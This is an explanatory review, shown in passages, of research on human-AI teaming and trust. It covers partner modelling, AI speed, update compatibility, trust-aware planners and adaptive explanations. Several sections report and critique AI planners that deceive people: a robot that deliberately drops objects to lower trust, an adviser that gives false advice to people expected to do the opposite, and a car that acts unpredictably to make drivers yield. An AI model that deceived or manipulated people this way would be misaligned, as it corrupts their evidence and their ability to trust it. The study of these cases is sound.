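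The difference between 60% and 79% could have been due to chance. Several people didn't believe the robot's claim to know best, which they couldn't check, and one wondered whether someone had programmed it to oppose them. Trust was about the same when the robot made direct requests as when it said nothing.

All these experiments assume that the robot is right about the better strategy. If the robot had a faulty map, the same calculation would make it lead its most cooperative partners into a mistake that only stubborn partners would avoid. Everyone complied with the spoken requests, so people might also comply when the robot is wrong. A safer calculation would include the probability that the robot is wrong and treat a refusal as possible evidence about the task as well as about the person.

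### Recognising a partner's playing style

There may be no single best strategy. In Overcooked, the cooking game described in the previous section, the AI's best move depends on how its partner plays. An agent trained only with copies of itself can do badly with people because it has learned to expect its own habits. Designers can instead train an agent to recognise a range of styles:

1. They collect different styles, either by grouping recordings of people playing together or by training simulated players that behave differently from one another.
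2. They use reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error with a score, to train a good response to each style.
3. When the agent meets a new person, it estimates which style the person is following and uses the matching response.

Suppose there are two styles. Specialists fetch an onion on 80% of their trips and a plate on the rest, while all-rounders fetch an onion on 30%. If the agent starts with even odds and sees the person fetch an onion, the probability that the person is a specialist rises to 73%. After a second onion, it rises to 88%, and the agent takes over the plates.

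The agent has now changed the situation it is trying to interpret. An all-rounder who sees the agent handling the plates will probably fetch onions too, so a third onion is no longer evidence of specialism. If the agent still used the original percentages, it would raise its estimate that the person is a specialist to 95%. It would treat the person's response to its own behaviour as evidence of their style, and might never discover that they would rather share both jobs. To avoid this, the designer has to estimate how people with each style respond to each of the agent's actions.

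It is hard to judge how well such agents work with real people. The 2025 and 2026 Hanabi results came from language models playing with each other. Of the two tests with people described earlier, only the one with the Socratic coach found a clear improvement in scores. Many studies of mutual adaptation are also small. *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation* (2025) lists one with two participants, another with 36, and the table-carrying study, which had 69.

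### Slowing an AI to human speed

Simulated partners may also differ from people in ways that designers don't think to vary, such as speed. In *Temporal Alignment Impacts Human–AI Collaboration in a Cooperative Task*, Roessling, McDonald and Gonzalez (2026) trained an Overcooked agent with copies of itself. The agent made a decision on every frame of the game, far faster than any person. Ninety-one people played 20 rounds with the agent at this speed, and another 85 played with it slowed to the pace of human players. For comparison, 62 pairs of people played together.

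The researchers divided the average score of the human-AI teams by that of the human pairs or the AI pairs, whichever was higher. A result above 1 would mean that the human-AI teams scored higher on average than both other kinds of pair. The result was 0.13 at full speed and 0.75 at human speed.

These two figures exaggerate the improvement. At full speed, the AI pairs outscored the human pairs, so they were the standard for the human-AI teams. Slowing the AI brought its pairs down to the human level, which made that standard easier to reach. The researchers also tested the two speeds in separate studies, without randomly assigning people to them. Even so, the human-AI teams came closer to the human pairs when the AI was slower, though they still scored significantly less. The researchers kept only 55% of the people they recruited for human pairs, compared with 90% and 78% of those who played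 with the fast and slow AI. If the remaining human pairs were unusually good, their scores were too high a standard.

The AI's speed also changed how the teams divided the work. People did more than the fast AI at every job. The slow AI handled more of the onions, while people did more of the plating and serving. Roessling and colleagues point out that the agent had trained only with partners that moved as fast as it did, so a human partner was unlike any it had trained with. They suggest training agents with partners of many speeds.

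### When an update breaks what users have learned

People learn where a particular AI tends to fail, and a software update can make this knowledge wrong overnight. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, propose a score for how well an update preserves what worked before:

compatibility = cases that both versions get right / cases that the old version got right

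Researchers tested the effect of AI updates in a game where online workers judged whether objects were defective. For each object, a worker could accept the AI's answer or pay for a correct one. Accepting a right answer earned 4 cents and accepting a wrong one lost 16. Paying earned nothing, because the cost cancelled out the reward. The AI was right 80% of the time, so always accepting its answer also earned nothing on average. Workers could make money only by learning which objects the AI got wrong.

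Suppose that the old version is wrong about the 20 blue squares in every 100 objects and right about the other 80. A worker who has learned this pays for the blue squares and accepts the rest, and earns $3.20. Two possible updates each raise the AI's accuracy to 85%:

| | Errors per 100 objects | Compatibility | Earnings with the old habit | Earnings after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 20 blue squares | | $3.20 | |
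| Compatible update | 15 of the blue squares | 80 / 80 = 1 | $3.20 | $3.40 |
| Incompatible update | 15 red circles | 65 / 80 = 0.81 | $0.20 | $3.40 |

After the incompatible update, the worker needlessly pays for the blue squares and accepts 15 wrong answers about red circles. The same pattern appeared in the experiment, where workers played 150 rounds and the AI's accuracy rose from 80% to 85% halfway through. Workers who got an incompatible update did worse than they would have with the old version, because they had to relearn when the AI makes errors. Compatible updates improved workers' results.

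Bansal and colleagues then checked whether ordinary training produces compatible updates. They trained models to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. Compatibility ranged from 0.40 to 0.76, although the new models were better at every task. To raise it, they changed the training objective, which measures how bad the model's errors are:

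new objective = ordinary error + *λ* × ordinary error on cases the old version got right

If *λ* is 1, a mistake on a case that the old version got right counts double. The researchers could usually gain some compatibility this way with little loss of accuracy, but high compatibility required a larger loss.

The score can still be high when an update is harmful, because it gives every new error the same weight. Suppose a system predicts which of 1,000 patients will return to hospital. The old version makes 50 errors, all about younger patients. Their doctor has learned to check those predictions and catches 40 of the errors, so 10 get through. A new version makes only 20 errors, but all concern elderly patients, whose predictions the doctor no longer checks. All 20 errors get through, twice as many as before, even though compatibility is 930 / 950, or 0.98.

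Bansal and colleagues also define compatibility for a single user, based only on the cases where that person trusts the AI, and the new version would fail this test for this doctor. They suggest that tracking each user's beliefs may be too difficult for a widely used system, but an AI that already keeps a user model could at least warn people about new errors in cases where they usually accept its answers without checking.

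Machine-learning researchers have since found such new errors, often called "negative flips", in updated image classifiers and language models. This supports the finding that better models can fail where older ones succeeded, but confirming the effect on teams would still require studying people who keep working with an AI through an update. A test with professionals and a current language model would be especially useful, because users can't describe a chatbot's errors as simply as "blue squares".

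### Getting to know an AI before the work starts

A briefing might spare people some of this trial and error, whether an AI is new or has just changed. Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues (2025), in *Model Cards for AI Teammates*, had 60 people fly simulated reconnaissance missions with an AI that followed fixed rules. The person and the AI each flew an aircraft and had four minutes to identify targets and their weapons. They could identify targets from a safe distance, but to identify the weapons they had to fly within range of them. The AI's aircraft was tougher, so it made sense to have the AI identify the weapons.

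One group of 20 read a six-page document about how the AI made decisions and what it did well or badly. Another group flew a practice round with it, and the rest had neither. Each person then flew four missions:

| Preparation | Average score | Standard deviation | Quiz on the AI's behaviour (out of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document | 1,287 | 140 | 1.85 |
| Practice round | 1,295 | 253 | 1.84 |
| Neither | 1,275 | 236 | 1.50 |

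None of the differences in scores or quiz results was statistically significant. Preparation mainly changed how people played at first. Both prepared groups were quicker to send the AI to identify weapons, but by the last two missions the third group was using similar strategies. A model of that group's preferences based on its early commands would soon have been out of date.

Each kind of preparation also had drawbacks. Many people who had read the document left all the dangerous work to the AI. This reliably earned about 1,300 points but ruled out a large bonus for finishing early, because the AI couldn't identify every weapon in time on its own. Eight of the 20 readers said they needed a mission or two before they could apply what they had read. Those who had practised were more willing to let the AI choose its own priorities, but reported more effort and frustration. Bowers and colleagues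 recommend combining the two methods but did not test the combination.

### Five weeks with the same teammate

Most experiments on human-AI teams last no more than a day, so their results may be misleading. Schmutz and colleagues report that trust in AI teammates tends to fall over time because people expect too much of them at first, whereas trust between human teammates tends to grow.

In *Out of sync*, Nixon, Choi and colleagues (2026) followed 48 undergraduates in 17 teams over five weeks. Each week, the teams spent about 10 minutes solving a problem in a chat with an AI teammate called Alex Ivy, which ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Software prompted Alex to speak when, for instance, the team agreed very quickly or somebody fell silent. In nine teams, Alex questioned the group's ideas. In the other eight, it encouraged quiet members and acknowledged overlooked contributions, but was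 not allowed to propose solutions. The main analysis leaves out the third session because of a technical fault and covers the other four.

Students rated the supportive version as less helpful than the other version in every session. Their ratings of both versions rose and fell with how much Alex said each week. The trust in AI that students reported before the course did not predict how high their ratings were or how they changed, which is another reason not to rely on a questionnaire from the start of term.

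Students' ratings of their team's collaboration changed more slowly. These ratings covered how well members combined ideas, built on them and dealt with disagreements. Teams with the supportive version started below the others and finished above them, and positive words in the students' spoken reflections followed a similar pattern. If the study had ended after the first week, the questioning version would have looked better on both helpfulness and collaboration.

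The supportive version may have gradually helped its teams include everyone. But some students described it as an "annoying cheerleader", and the teams that found Alex least helpful improved most, so they may have bonded over putting up with it. Nixon and colleagues consider both explanations possible. They also note that they tested the pattern on the same data in which they first noticed it, so it needs confirming in a new study.

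In this study, too, the students did most of the adjusting. Alex kept its role from week to week but had no memory of individual students, so the study couldn't test what happens when an AI builds up a model of each person over the same five weeks. The study compared two versions of Alex but included no teams that worked without it. It measured how students felt about their collaboration but didn't measure the quality of their solutions.

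## Planning actions that take trust into account

Chen and colleagues used the choices and trust ratings of 222 people to model how trust changes and how it affects what people do. They built both models into the table-clearing robot's planner, which they call the trust-POMDP. The joystick robot's designers, by contrast, chose their penalty for lost trust without measuring it.

### How the trust-POMDP works

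The planner holds a probability for each level of the person's trust, from 1 to 7, the range of Muir's questionnaire.

One model predicts how an outcome changes trust:

average new trust = *a* × old trust + *b*

Each combination of an object (bottle, can or glass) and an outcome (the robot succeeds, the robot fails or the person steps in) has its own *a* and *b*. The model also includes random variation around the average. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a success gives 0.8 × old trust + 1.4, and a failure gives 0.7 × old trust + 0.3. If a person's trust is 2, a success raises it to 3 and a failure lowers it to 1.7. If it is 6, a success raises it only to 6.2, but a failure lowers it to 4.5. Chen and colleagues likewise found that the higher a person's trust, the more a failure reduced it and the less a success added. When the person stepped in, trust stayed about the same or fell slightly.

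The other model predicts whether the person lets the robot try:

belief in success = S(*c* × trust + *d*)

chance of letting it try = S(belief × points for success + (1 − belief) × points for failure)

S(*x*) is 1 / (1 + e^−*x*), the curve from item response theory. The values of *c* and *d* differ between objects, so a person with a given level of trust can be confident about the can and doubtful about the glass.

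The break-even point for the glass is a 75% belief in success. At 60%, the expected result is 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 9, or −1.8 points, and the model gives a 14% chance that the person lets the robot try. At 90%, the expected result is +1.8 points and the chance is 86%. The table shows how this depends on trust if *c* is 0.9 and *d* is −3.2, which are also invented values:

| Trust | Belief that the robot will manage the glass | Chance of letting it try |
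|---|---|---|
| 3 | 38% | 1% |
| 4 | 60% | 14% |
| 5 | 79% | 61% |
| 6 | 90% | 86% |
| 7 | 96% | 92% |

Changes in trust matter most in the middle of the scale here. Raising trust from 4 to 6 makes the person about six times as likely to let the robot try, but raising it from 6 to 7 makes little difference.

The formula works less well for bottles. A bottle is worth only 1 point, and S(1) is 0.73, so the model gives a 27% chance that a person will stop the robot even if they are certain it will succeed.

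The planner then works out the best action for each combination of remaining objects and trust probabilities. Chen and colleagues estimate that their planning algorithm could handle about nine objects. Larger tasks would need a method that plans only from the current situation.

### What happened when people used it

Chen and colleagues checked whether trust was worth including by fitting a second model in which a person's belief in the robot never changes. Adding trust improved the fit only slightly, from a log-likelihood of −156.4 to −153.4 (closer to zero is better). The model with trust has about four more adjustable numbers. A common rule of thumb is to subtract one unit of log-likelihood for each of these, which would cancel the gain.

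In experiments by Chen and colleagues, the trust-POMDP planner did better than a "myopic" planner that used the model without trust. The myopic planner reached for the objects in order of value, from the glass to the can to the bottles. The trust-POMDP planner started with the bottles and left the glass until last. The robot never dropped anything in these experiments, so the team lost points whenever the person intervened.

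| | Online, with videos (201 people) | Real robot (20 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in interventions on the can | 54% | 100% |
| Reduction in interventions on the glass | 31% | 71% |
| Gain in total points, in standard deviations | 0.4 | 1.5 |

The gain in points was statistically significant in both experiments. Each real-robot group had only 10 people, so a 71% reduction must mean that seven people stopped the myopic robot at the glass and two stopped the other robot.

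In the 2018 version of the paper, average trust did not differ significantly between the two planners. Because early successes build more trust, the myopic robot gained a lot of trust from people who let it take the glass at the start. The trust-POMDP's advantage came from reaching for the glass after trust had grown.

These experiments support starting with easy tasks, but they are weaker evidence for tracking each person's trust. They didn't include a robot that had no user model and followed a fixed rule to start with the safest objects, which might have done just as well.

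Chen and colleagues later used the real-robot data to model how trust changes in the first two steps separately from how it changes in the last three. With this model, the planner moves the can second instead of fourth, because an early success with the can raises trust more. They don't report testing the new plan with people.

### Dropping bottles on purpose

Chen and colleagues also ran the planner for a robot that drops the glass nine times out of ten, so the person should stop it. The planner's first solution was to have the robot reach for the glass right away, when trust is lowest and the person is most likely to step in.

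The researchers next allowed the robot to fail on purpose with any object, and cut the reward for moving a bottle from 1 point to 0.3. The planner now starts with the can to test the person's trust. If the person steps in, their trust is probably low already, and the robot soon reaches for the glass. If they let it take the can, the robot deliberately fails with the bottles to lower their trust, and reaches for the glass last.

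Fumbling three bottles gives up 0.9 points, and each attempt at the glass loses 7.8 points on average, so the planner gains by fumbling if it makes the person at least 12 percentage points less likely to allow the attempt. At the original reward of 1 point per bottle, fumbling would have to make the person at least 38 percentage points less likely to allow it.

Over 10,000 simulated runs, this planner averaged −1.33 points, compared with −1.67 for one that maximised trust. (The 2018 version of the paper gave −1.36 and −1.65.) The difference is statistically significant but small, at a tenth of a standard deviation. Chen and colleagues did not test the deliberate failures on people.

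The comparison also leaves out an honest planner, one that maximises points but never fails on purpose. Such a planner could score about −1.67 or better by copying the moves of the planner that maximises trust, which has no reason to fail on purpose. Deliberate failure therefore gained at most about a third of a point over honest planning.

### Is this deception?

Chen and colleagues describe the fumbles as calibrating trust, because they bring a person's excessive trust down towards what the robot can do. The person also benefits, since the glass is less likely to break.

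The objection is that the robot creates false evidence. It can carry bottles, but someone who has watched it drop three has good reason to think it can't. Their trust becomes more accurate for the glass but less accurate for bottles, so next time they may clear all the bottles themselves. The planner doesn't account for this because it represents trust in the whole robot as one number and plans only until the table is clear.

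The planner also assumes that people don't expect a robot to deceive them, but they may once they learn that some robots do. *Should Benevolent Deception be Allowed in EHMI?* (2025) examined well-meant deception by the external displays that automated vehicles use to communicate with other road users. Participants who knew that a display might deceive them trusted it less, whether or not it did. If this also holds for robot arms, deliberate failures could make people doubt even robots that don't deceive them.

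Researchers disagree about whether a good purpose justifies deception. *Toward Ethical Robotic Behavior in Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2022) surveyed experts and members of the public about cases such as a robot that plays a game badly so a child can win. That robot also hides its ability, but the child isn't relying on the game to judge what the robot can safely do.

*Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems* (2019) gives the example of a personal assistant that tells its user white lies to get them to eat healthily. It points out that model reconciliation could also move a person's model of the task towards a false one. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) proposes that AI systems should understand people's mental models without exploiting them "with intent to cause harm". But this rule would permit both the white lies and the fumbled bottles, because neither is meant to harm anyone.

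Chen and colleagues give two reasons for not relying on a warning that the robot will probably drop the glass. Their robot arm can't speak, and people may ignore warnings once they trust a machine. The researchers cite Tesla drivers who take their hands off the wheel despite instructions, because the car has driven well for thousands of miles.

The Tesla example is a good argument against relying on a general warning given in advance, but it is less convincing against a specific request made when the robot needs help. In the online table-carrying experiment, everyone complied with such requests. A robot arm that can't speak could light up a sign or leave the glass on the table. Chen and colleagues' model includes neither option, because the robot has to keep reaching for objects until the table is clear. The planner may therefore have chosen deception partly because its designers gave it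 no honest way to hand over the glass.

Other models include messages. In *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025), a person decides whether to let a robot make each delivery or make it themselves. If the robot fails, it can respond in one of four ways, and its response helps determine whether the person's trust is high or low on the next trip. A planner that used this model could choose what the robot says as well as what it does.

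One way to judge a plan is to ask whether it would still work if the person knew the reason for it. A robot could say that it is starting with the bottles so that the person can see how well it grips, and its successes would still be real evidence. If it said that it was dropping bottles on purpose, the drops would lose their effect on the person's trust.

A robot can also use people's trust to help them understand it. Losey and Sadigh (2019), in *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust*, modelled people who don't know a robot's goal and assume that its actions are the best way to achieve that goal. A robot that expects people to assume this can choose its actions partly for what they communicate. In their study, the resulting communicative behaviour made users more involved.

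### When false advice pays

A planner can also learn to mislead people even when its designers did not build in deliberate failure. *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (Guo, Shi and Yang, 2021) simulates a person and a robot searching 15 sites for threats. The robot scans each site and advises the person whether to wear heavy protective gear, which prevents injury but takes time to put on. Trust follows the Beta model described earlier, and the person takes the robot's advice with a probability equal to their trust.

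Guo and colleagues compared two assumptions about what people do when they reject the advice. In the "disuse" model, they use their own judgement. In the "reverse psychology" model, they do the opposite of what the robot recommends. With the scoring in the simulation, each site has these costs:

| | Gear on | Gear off |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 61 | 110 |
| No threat | 50 | 6 |

Suppose that the chance of a threat is 6%. The average cost is about 51 with the gear and 12 without it, so the honest advice is to leave it off. But if the person's trust is 0.3 and they follow the reverse psychology model, they will put it on 70% of the time:

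- honest advice: 0.3 × 12 + 0.7 × 51 = 39
- false advice: 0.3 × 51 + 0.7 × 12 = 24

False advice saves about 15 points. The site will probably turn out to be safe, so the robot will look wrong and the person will trust it even less. That makes the person more likely to do the opposite of what the robot advises next time, and the robot can steer someone who always does the opposite as easily as someone who always obeys.

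The planner did not give false advice under the disuse model, because false advice can't steer people who use their own judgement. The risk of false advice therefore depends on what the designer assumes about people. Guo and colleagues cite research in which people used reverse psychology on each other, but their own study was only a simulation.

A wrong assumption can be expensive. The table gives average scores for a robot with accurate sensors when the person's trust starts at 0.33 (closer to zero is better):

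| Planner | If people do the opposite | If people use their own judgement | Trust at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes that people do the opposite | −768 | −809 | 0.22 |
| Same, with a bonus for gaining trust | −833 | −763 | 0.35 |
| Assumes that people use their own judgement | −878 | −711 | 0.48 |

The planner that gives false advice scores 110 points more than the one in the bottom row if people do the opposite of what it says, and 98 fewer if they don't. It scores higher on average only if at least 47% of people do the opposite. Even then, it leaves people with much less trust in the robot, which could make them stop using it.

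### Paying the robot to be trusted

Guo and colleagues' remedy is the bonus in the table, which gives the planner extra points whenever its advice turns out to be right. The bonus is about 30 points at the first site, 6 at the fifth and almost none at the fifteenth. In the example above, honest advice has a 94% chance of earning the bonus and false advice has a 6% chance. At the first site, honesty is worth about 27 extra points, more than the 15 that false advice saves. At the fifth site, it is worth only about 5. These figures are for each site alone, whereas the planner also takes later sites into account. In the simulation, the bonus corrected the robot's behaviour in most situations early in the mission, but false advice returned at the last site.

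The bonus barely lowered the team's score when trust started high, but it could lower the score more when trust started low. Bhat and colleagues used a similar shrinking bonus in their house-searching experiment. Their planner assumed that people who rejected its advice would do the opposite. They did not compare it with one that had no bonus, so their experiment doesn't show whether the bonus works with people.

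A designer also has to decide how large the bonus should be. Guo, Yang and Shi (2023), in *Reward Shaping for Building Trustworthy Robots in Sequential Human-Robot Interaction*, give each state of trust a value, Φ, and pay the robot for the change in it:

bonus = Φ(new trust) − Φ(old trust)

(The full version also gives later points less weight.) Over a whole mission, the values in between cancel out and the total bonus depends only on where trust starts and ends, so the robot can't earn more by repeatedly lowering trust and rebuilding it. This also limits how many task points the planner will give up to earn the bonus. If the best and worst possible endings differ by 30 points in Φ, the limit is 30 task points.

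The limit applies to the cost and doesn't guarantee honesty. Over 15 sites, a limit of 30 allows a bonus of about 2 points for each correct recommendation, far too little to outweigh the 15 points that false advice saved in the example. A limit of 300 allows about 20 points, which is enough. The paper's simulations, which involved no people, show a similar pattern. Honest advice became more common with a limit of 30, and the robot gave it in most situations with a limit of 300.

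The same method can steer trust towards a chosen level, which seems closer to calibration than simply raising it. But when trust is above that level, the robot earns the bonus for lowering it, even by giving false advice or fumbling a bottle. A designer who wants honesty could instead forbid the robot from recommending anything it estimates to be worse than another option, and accept any drawbacks.

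### Learning what the person cares about

People may also reject good advice because they have different priorities. In the house-searching task, for example, using the armoured robot takes longer but protects the soldier. *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat and Shi, 2023) presents a planner that learns each person's priorities from their choices. Someone who sends in the armoured robot even when a threat is unlikely probably cares more about health than time.

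The planner has to separate priorities from trust, since either can lead a person to reject a recommendation. It uses this rule:

chance of following the advice = trust + (1 − trust) × chance of making the same choice anyway

If trust is 0.6 and the person's own priorities alone give them a 20% chance of making the recommended choice, their overall chance of making it is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 68%. Bayes' rule then gives more weight to priorities that make the person's actual choices more likely.

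Fifty-four students took part in two experiments. In each, they searched 40 sites with each of three advisers. The first adviser assumed that the person shared its priorities. The second learned the person's priorities and used them to predict trust and behaviour, but still acted on its own priorities. The third learned the person's priorities and adopted them. The software started from priorities estimated from earlier participants in the first experiment, and with no information about people's priorities in the second.

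| | Assumes shared priorities | Learns but keeps its own | Learns and adopts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust, good starting estimate (30 people) | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Average trust, no information (24 people) | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Advice followed out of 40, no information | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |

When the adviser had no good starting estimate, adopting the person's priorities clearly raised trust, but merely knowing them did not. The team's performance, weighted by what each person said they cared about, did not differ significantly between the advisers in either experiment.

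When the software started with a good estimate, learning brought no benefit, and people were less willing to rely on the adviser that adapted than on the one that assumed shared priorities. Bhat and Shi suggest that adapting made the adviser less predictable. Average trust in all three advisers was higher in this experiment than in the best adviser in the other one. The two experiments had different participants, so the comparison is rough, but starting with a good estimate of people's priorities in general seems to have helped trust more than learning each person's priorities from nothing. The participants were students at one university and mostly favoured health over time, so a general estimate would probably work less well for a more varied group. *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2024) also reports that adapting to a person's values helps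 trust when the robot lacks a good starting estimate.

### When the robot wants the person to give way

Learning a person's priorities won't remove every conflict. A self-driving car may need another driver to slow down so it can merge, but the driver may prefer not to. If the car always yields, regular commuters can learn to block it. *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that estimates whether the driver thinks the car will yield. It can then act predictably to build trust, or unpredictably so that the driver stays cautious. Before choosing a plan, it rules out those it predicts could cause a collision or fail at the task.

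Thirty people each drove through 20 merges in a simulator with three versions of the system. One version always tried to build trust, and another always tried to influence the driver. The third, adaptive version switched to influencing the driver when too few recent merges had succeeded or when the driver seemed to expect it to yield.

| Median rating out of 7 | Builds trust | Adapts | Influences |
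|---|---|---|---|
| Trust that the car would behave safely | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Comfort | 5 | 4 | 2 |

The adaptive version was about as effective at making drivers give way as the version that always tried to influence them, and drivers trusted it significantly more. But its median trust rating of 3 was still below the middle of the scale, and drivers found its behaviour harder to anticipate than the trust-building version's.

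Mun and colleagues also report a simulation in which an assertive but predictable car had little influence on drivers, and conclude that unpredictability is what makes drivers yield. But they had programmed the simulated drivers to become cautious when uncertain and aggressive when the car was predictable, so the result was largely built into the simulation. The car and driver are also competing for space rather than working as a team, so this planner is a poor guide for an AI teammate. Keeping a colleague uncertain would undermine the shared expectations that help teams work together.

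### Setting conditions on trust

A designer can also state what must be true of trust instead of deciding how many points it is worth. Yu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications*, did this for a self-driving car whose driver can take over. The car chooses a route through a town where it may meet pedestrians, obstacles and oncoming trucks. In one task, it has to:

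- visit three junctions in a given order
- never let the driver's trust fall below 2 out of 7
- arrive with at least a 50% probability that trust is 6 or higher

The planner combines these conditions with a hidden-trust model learned from 100 people online, and searches for the route most likely to meet all of them. It predicted success rates of 84% and 73% for two such tasks. In a driving simulator, 18 of the 21 participants (86%) completed the first task and 17 (81%) completed the second.

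It is less certain that planning for trust works better than ignoring it. Yu and colleagues report that the planned routes met the conditions 85% of the time, compared with 77.5% for the shortest routes. There were so few drives that this is a difference of about three drives. Average trust was 4.6 on the planned routes and 4.4 on the shortest ones.

These conditions can also set the wrong goal. Trust of at least 6 is appropriate only if the car is good enough to justify it, and a planner could satisfy the condition by choosing roads where the driver will see only incidents the car handles well. The same logic could set an upper limit on trust based on the car's actual reliability, which would be closer to calibration. Some drivers suggested a simpler improvement, saying they might have trusted the car more if they had noticed it braking earlier for pedestrians.

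## Changing explanations and pace to suit the user's trust

Srinivasan and Thomason tested three ways an AI adviser can respond to a person's trust without changing its advice. The adviser can add reasons for the advice, point out how the advice might be wrong, or make the person wait before deciding.

Earlier designers mostly gave everyone the same cues. In *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits*, Henrique and Santos (2025) review these attempts, including the displays of AI uncertainty that de Visser and colleagues studied in 2014 and the apologies, promises and warnings that de Visser's group proposed in 2019 to repair or lower trust. In 2020, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy found that showing the AI's confidence in each answer helped people calibrate their trust but did not improve decisions.

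Explanations were another popular cue, but according to the research that *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) reviews, they make people rely on an AI more without helping them tell right advice from wrong. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites evidence that people take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence. If explanations mainly push people towards accepting advice, it makes sense to save them for people who accept too little of it.

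### Thirty decisions with an adviser

As described earlier, participants answered each of 30 questions before and after seeing the AI's advice. They then learned who was right and rated their trust in the AI out of 10. The laypeople, 30 per condition, answered the school science questions. The doctors, 20 per condition, chose between four diagnoses for invented patients. On their own, the doctors were right 74% of the time.

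The AI in most of these experiments was simulated. The software picked a confidence level between 50% and 95%, then gave the right answer with that probability. Another version, used only with the science questions, overstated its confidence.

Without any intervention, doctors accepted 26% of wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise. Srinivasan and Thomason therefore tried changing the AI's explanations to suit the doctors' trust. When trust was below 5, the AI gave reasons for its answer. When trust was above 8, it gave reasons why the answer might be wrong. In between, it gave only the answer and its confidence.

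### What the correlations measure

Trust correlated strongly with reliance in all three set-ups (doctors, and laypeople with each version of the AI). The correlation was 0.80 to 0.95 with how often people switched to the AI's answer, 0.50 to 0.78 with over-reliance, and −0.90 to −0.74 with under-reliance.

These figures describe averages. The researchers pooled everyone's decisions, grouped them by trust rating, and correlated the ratings with the average behaviour at each rating. Averaging removes most of the variation between individual decisions. Suppose people switch 30% of the time at a trust rating of 0 and 70% of the time at 10, with the rate rising evenly in between. The correlation across the 11 averages is 1. But if each rating is equally common, the correlation between trust and individual decisions is only about 0.25, so software that had a person's trust rating would still often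 mispredict their next decision.

Pooling also mixes differences between people with changes within each person. If one participant always reports a trust of 3 and rarely switches, and another always reports 9 and usually switches, the pooled data show a strong relationship even though neither person's trust changed. The rule for intervening assumes that a rise or fall in someone's trust changes how that person decides, but these correlations can't establish that.

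### Adding reasons, doubts and pauses

The experiments with explanations are better evidence because the researchers randomly assigned people to conditions. The table gives the range of results across the three set-ups for decisions where the person initially disagreed with the AI.

| What the AI added | When | Effect on the error it targets | Improvement in final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons for its answer | Trust below 5 | Under-reliance fell by 13–31% | 10–19% |
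| Reasons it might be wrong | Trust above 8 | Over-reliance fell by 10–23% | 8–20% |

Always showing reasons worked less well. It made the doctors' decisions less accurate, and among laypeople with the well-calibrated AI it increased under-reliance when trust was low. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people who saw an explanation every time saw many misleading ones and stopped believing them. Constant counter-arguments also helped less, and with the overconfident AI, people with high trust did worse with them than with no intervention. An AI that gave reasons when trust was low and counter-arguments when it was high did best overall in both set-ups where the researchers tried it.

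Pauses had mixed results. When trust was high, making people wait 10 seconds after they saw the advice reduced over-reliance. When trust was low, the software showed a message for 10 seconds before the answer, saying that the AI was thinking. The message was false, since the AI did no extra reasoning, and it didn't improve decisions.

The two delays came at different points, so the comparison doesn't show that waiting helps only trusting people. Some of the benefit of the supporting reasons may also have come from the wait, because people who received them couldn't answer until 15 seconds after the advice appeared. The researchers didn't test a silent wait after the advice with people whose trust was low.

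Another weakness of the comparisons at low and high trust is that an explanation can change a person's trust, and therefore whether their next decision counts as a low-trust one. If explanations raise the trust of the people who are easiest to persuade, those still below 5 later in the session are a different group from those below 5 without explanations. Comparing all decisions avoids this problem. The differences across all decisions were mostly in the same direction but smaller, and the researchers did not test them for statistical significance.

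Few people made enough decisions for Srinivasan and Thomason to measure the effect person by person. When they calculated separate scores for people with at least three relevant decisions, the trends were similar, but most conditions had fewer than 10 such people at low or high trust.

### A trial with a real language model

The researchers also tested the combined rule with Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model from 2024, and two groups of 30 laypeople. For each science question, the model produced 10 separate lines of reasoning. The most common answer among them became its advice, and the share that reached it became its confidence. When trust was low, the software showed one of the lines of reasoning behind the advice. When trust was high, it showed one that had reached the other answer, if there was one.

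| | No intervention | Adapts to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Under-reliance when trust is below 5 | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Over-reliance when trust is above 8 | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Final accuracy at either extreme | 58.4% | 67.8% |
| Under-reliance plus over-reliance at either extreme | 83.5% | 68.2% |

The last row helps answer the old complaint about explanations. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) adopts a definition of appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. Someone who accepted advice at random would accept right and wrong answers equally often, so their two error rates would add up to 100%. A total of 83.5% means people accepted right answers 16.5 percentage points more often than wrong ones, and with the adaptive version the gap was 31.8 points. So people became more selective, which a simple push towards or away from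 the AI wouldn't explain.

Part of this may come from how the software found its counter-arguments. If the model has a 95% chance of reaching the same answer each time, all 10 attempts will agree about 60% of the time, leaving no counter-argument to show. If the chance is 70%, they will all agree only about 3% of the time. People with high trust therefore saw counter-arguments mostly when the model was unsure, which is when doubt is most useful. The simulated AI always had a counter-argument to show, because the researchers had prepared one for every possible answer.

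### When high trust is right

The rule treats a trust rating of 9 as a warning sign, whatever the AI's record. Suppose a person is right on 70% of two-option questions, the AI is right on 95%, and their mistakes are independent. In 1,000 questions, they will disagree on 320, and the AI will be right on 285 of those. A person who always accepts the AI's answer gets those 285 right. If counter-arguments persuade them to reject a fifth of the AI's answers in these disagreements, whether right or wrong, they lose 57 correct answers and gain seven. The counter-arguments would help only if they led the person to reject wrong answers at more than eight times the rate of right ones.

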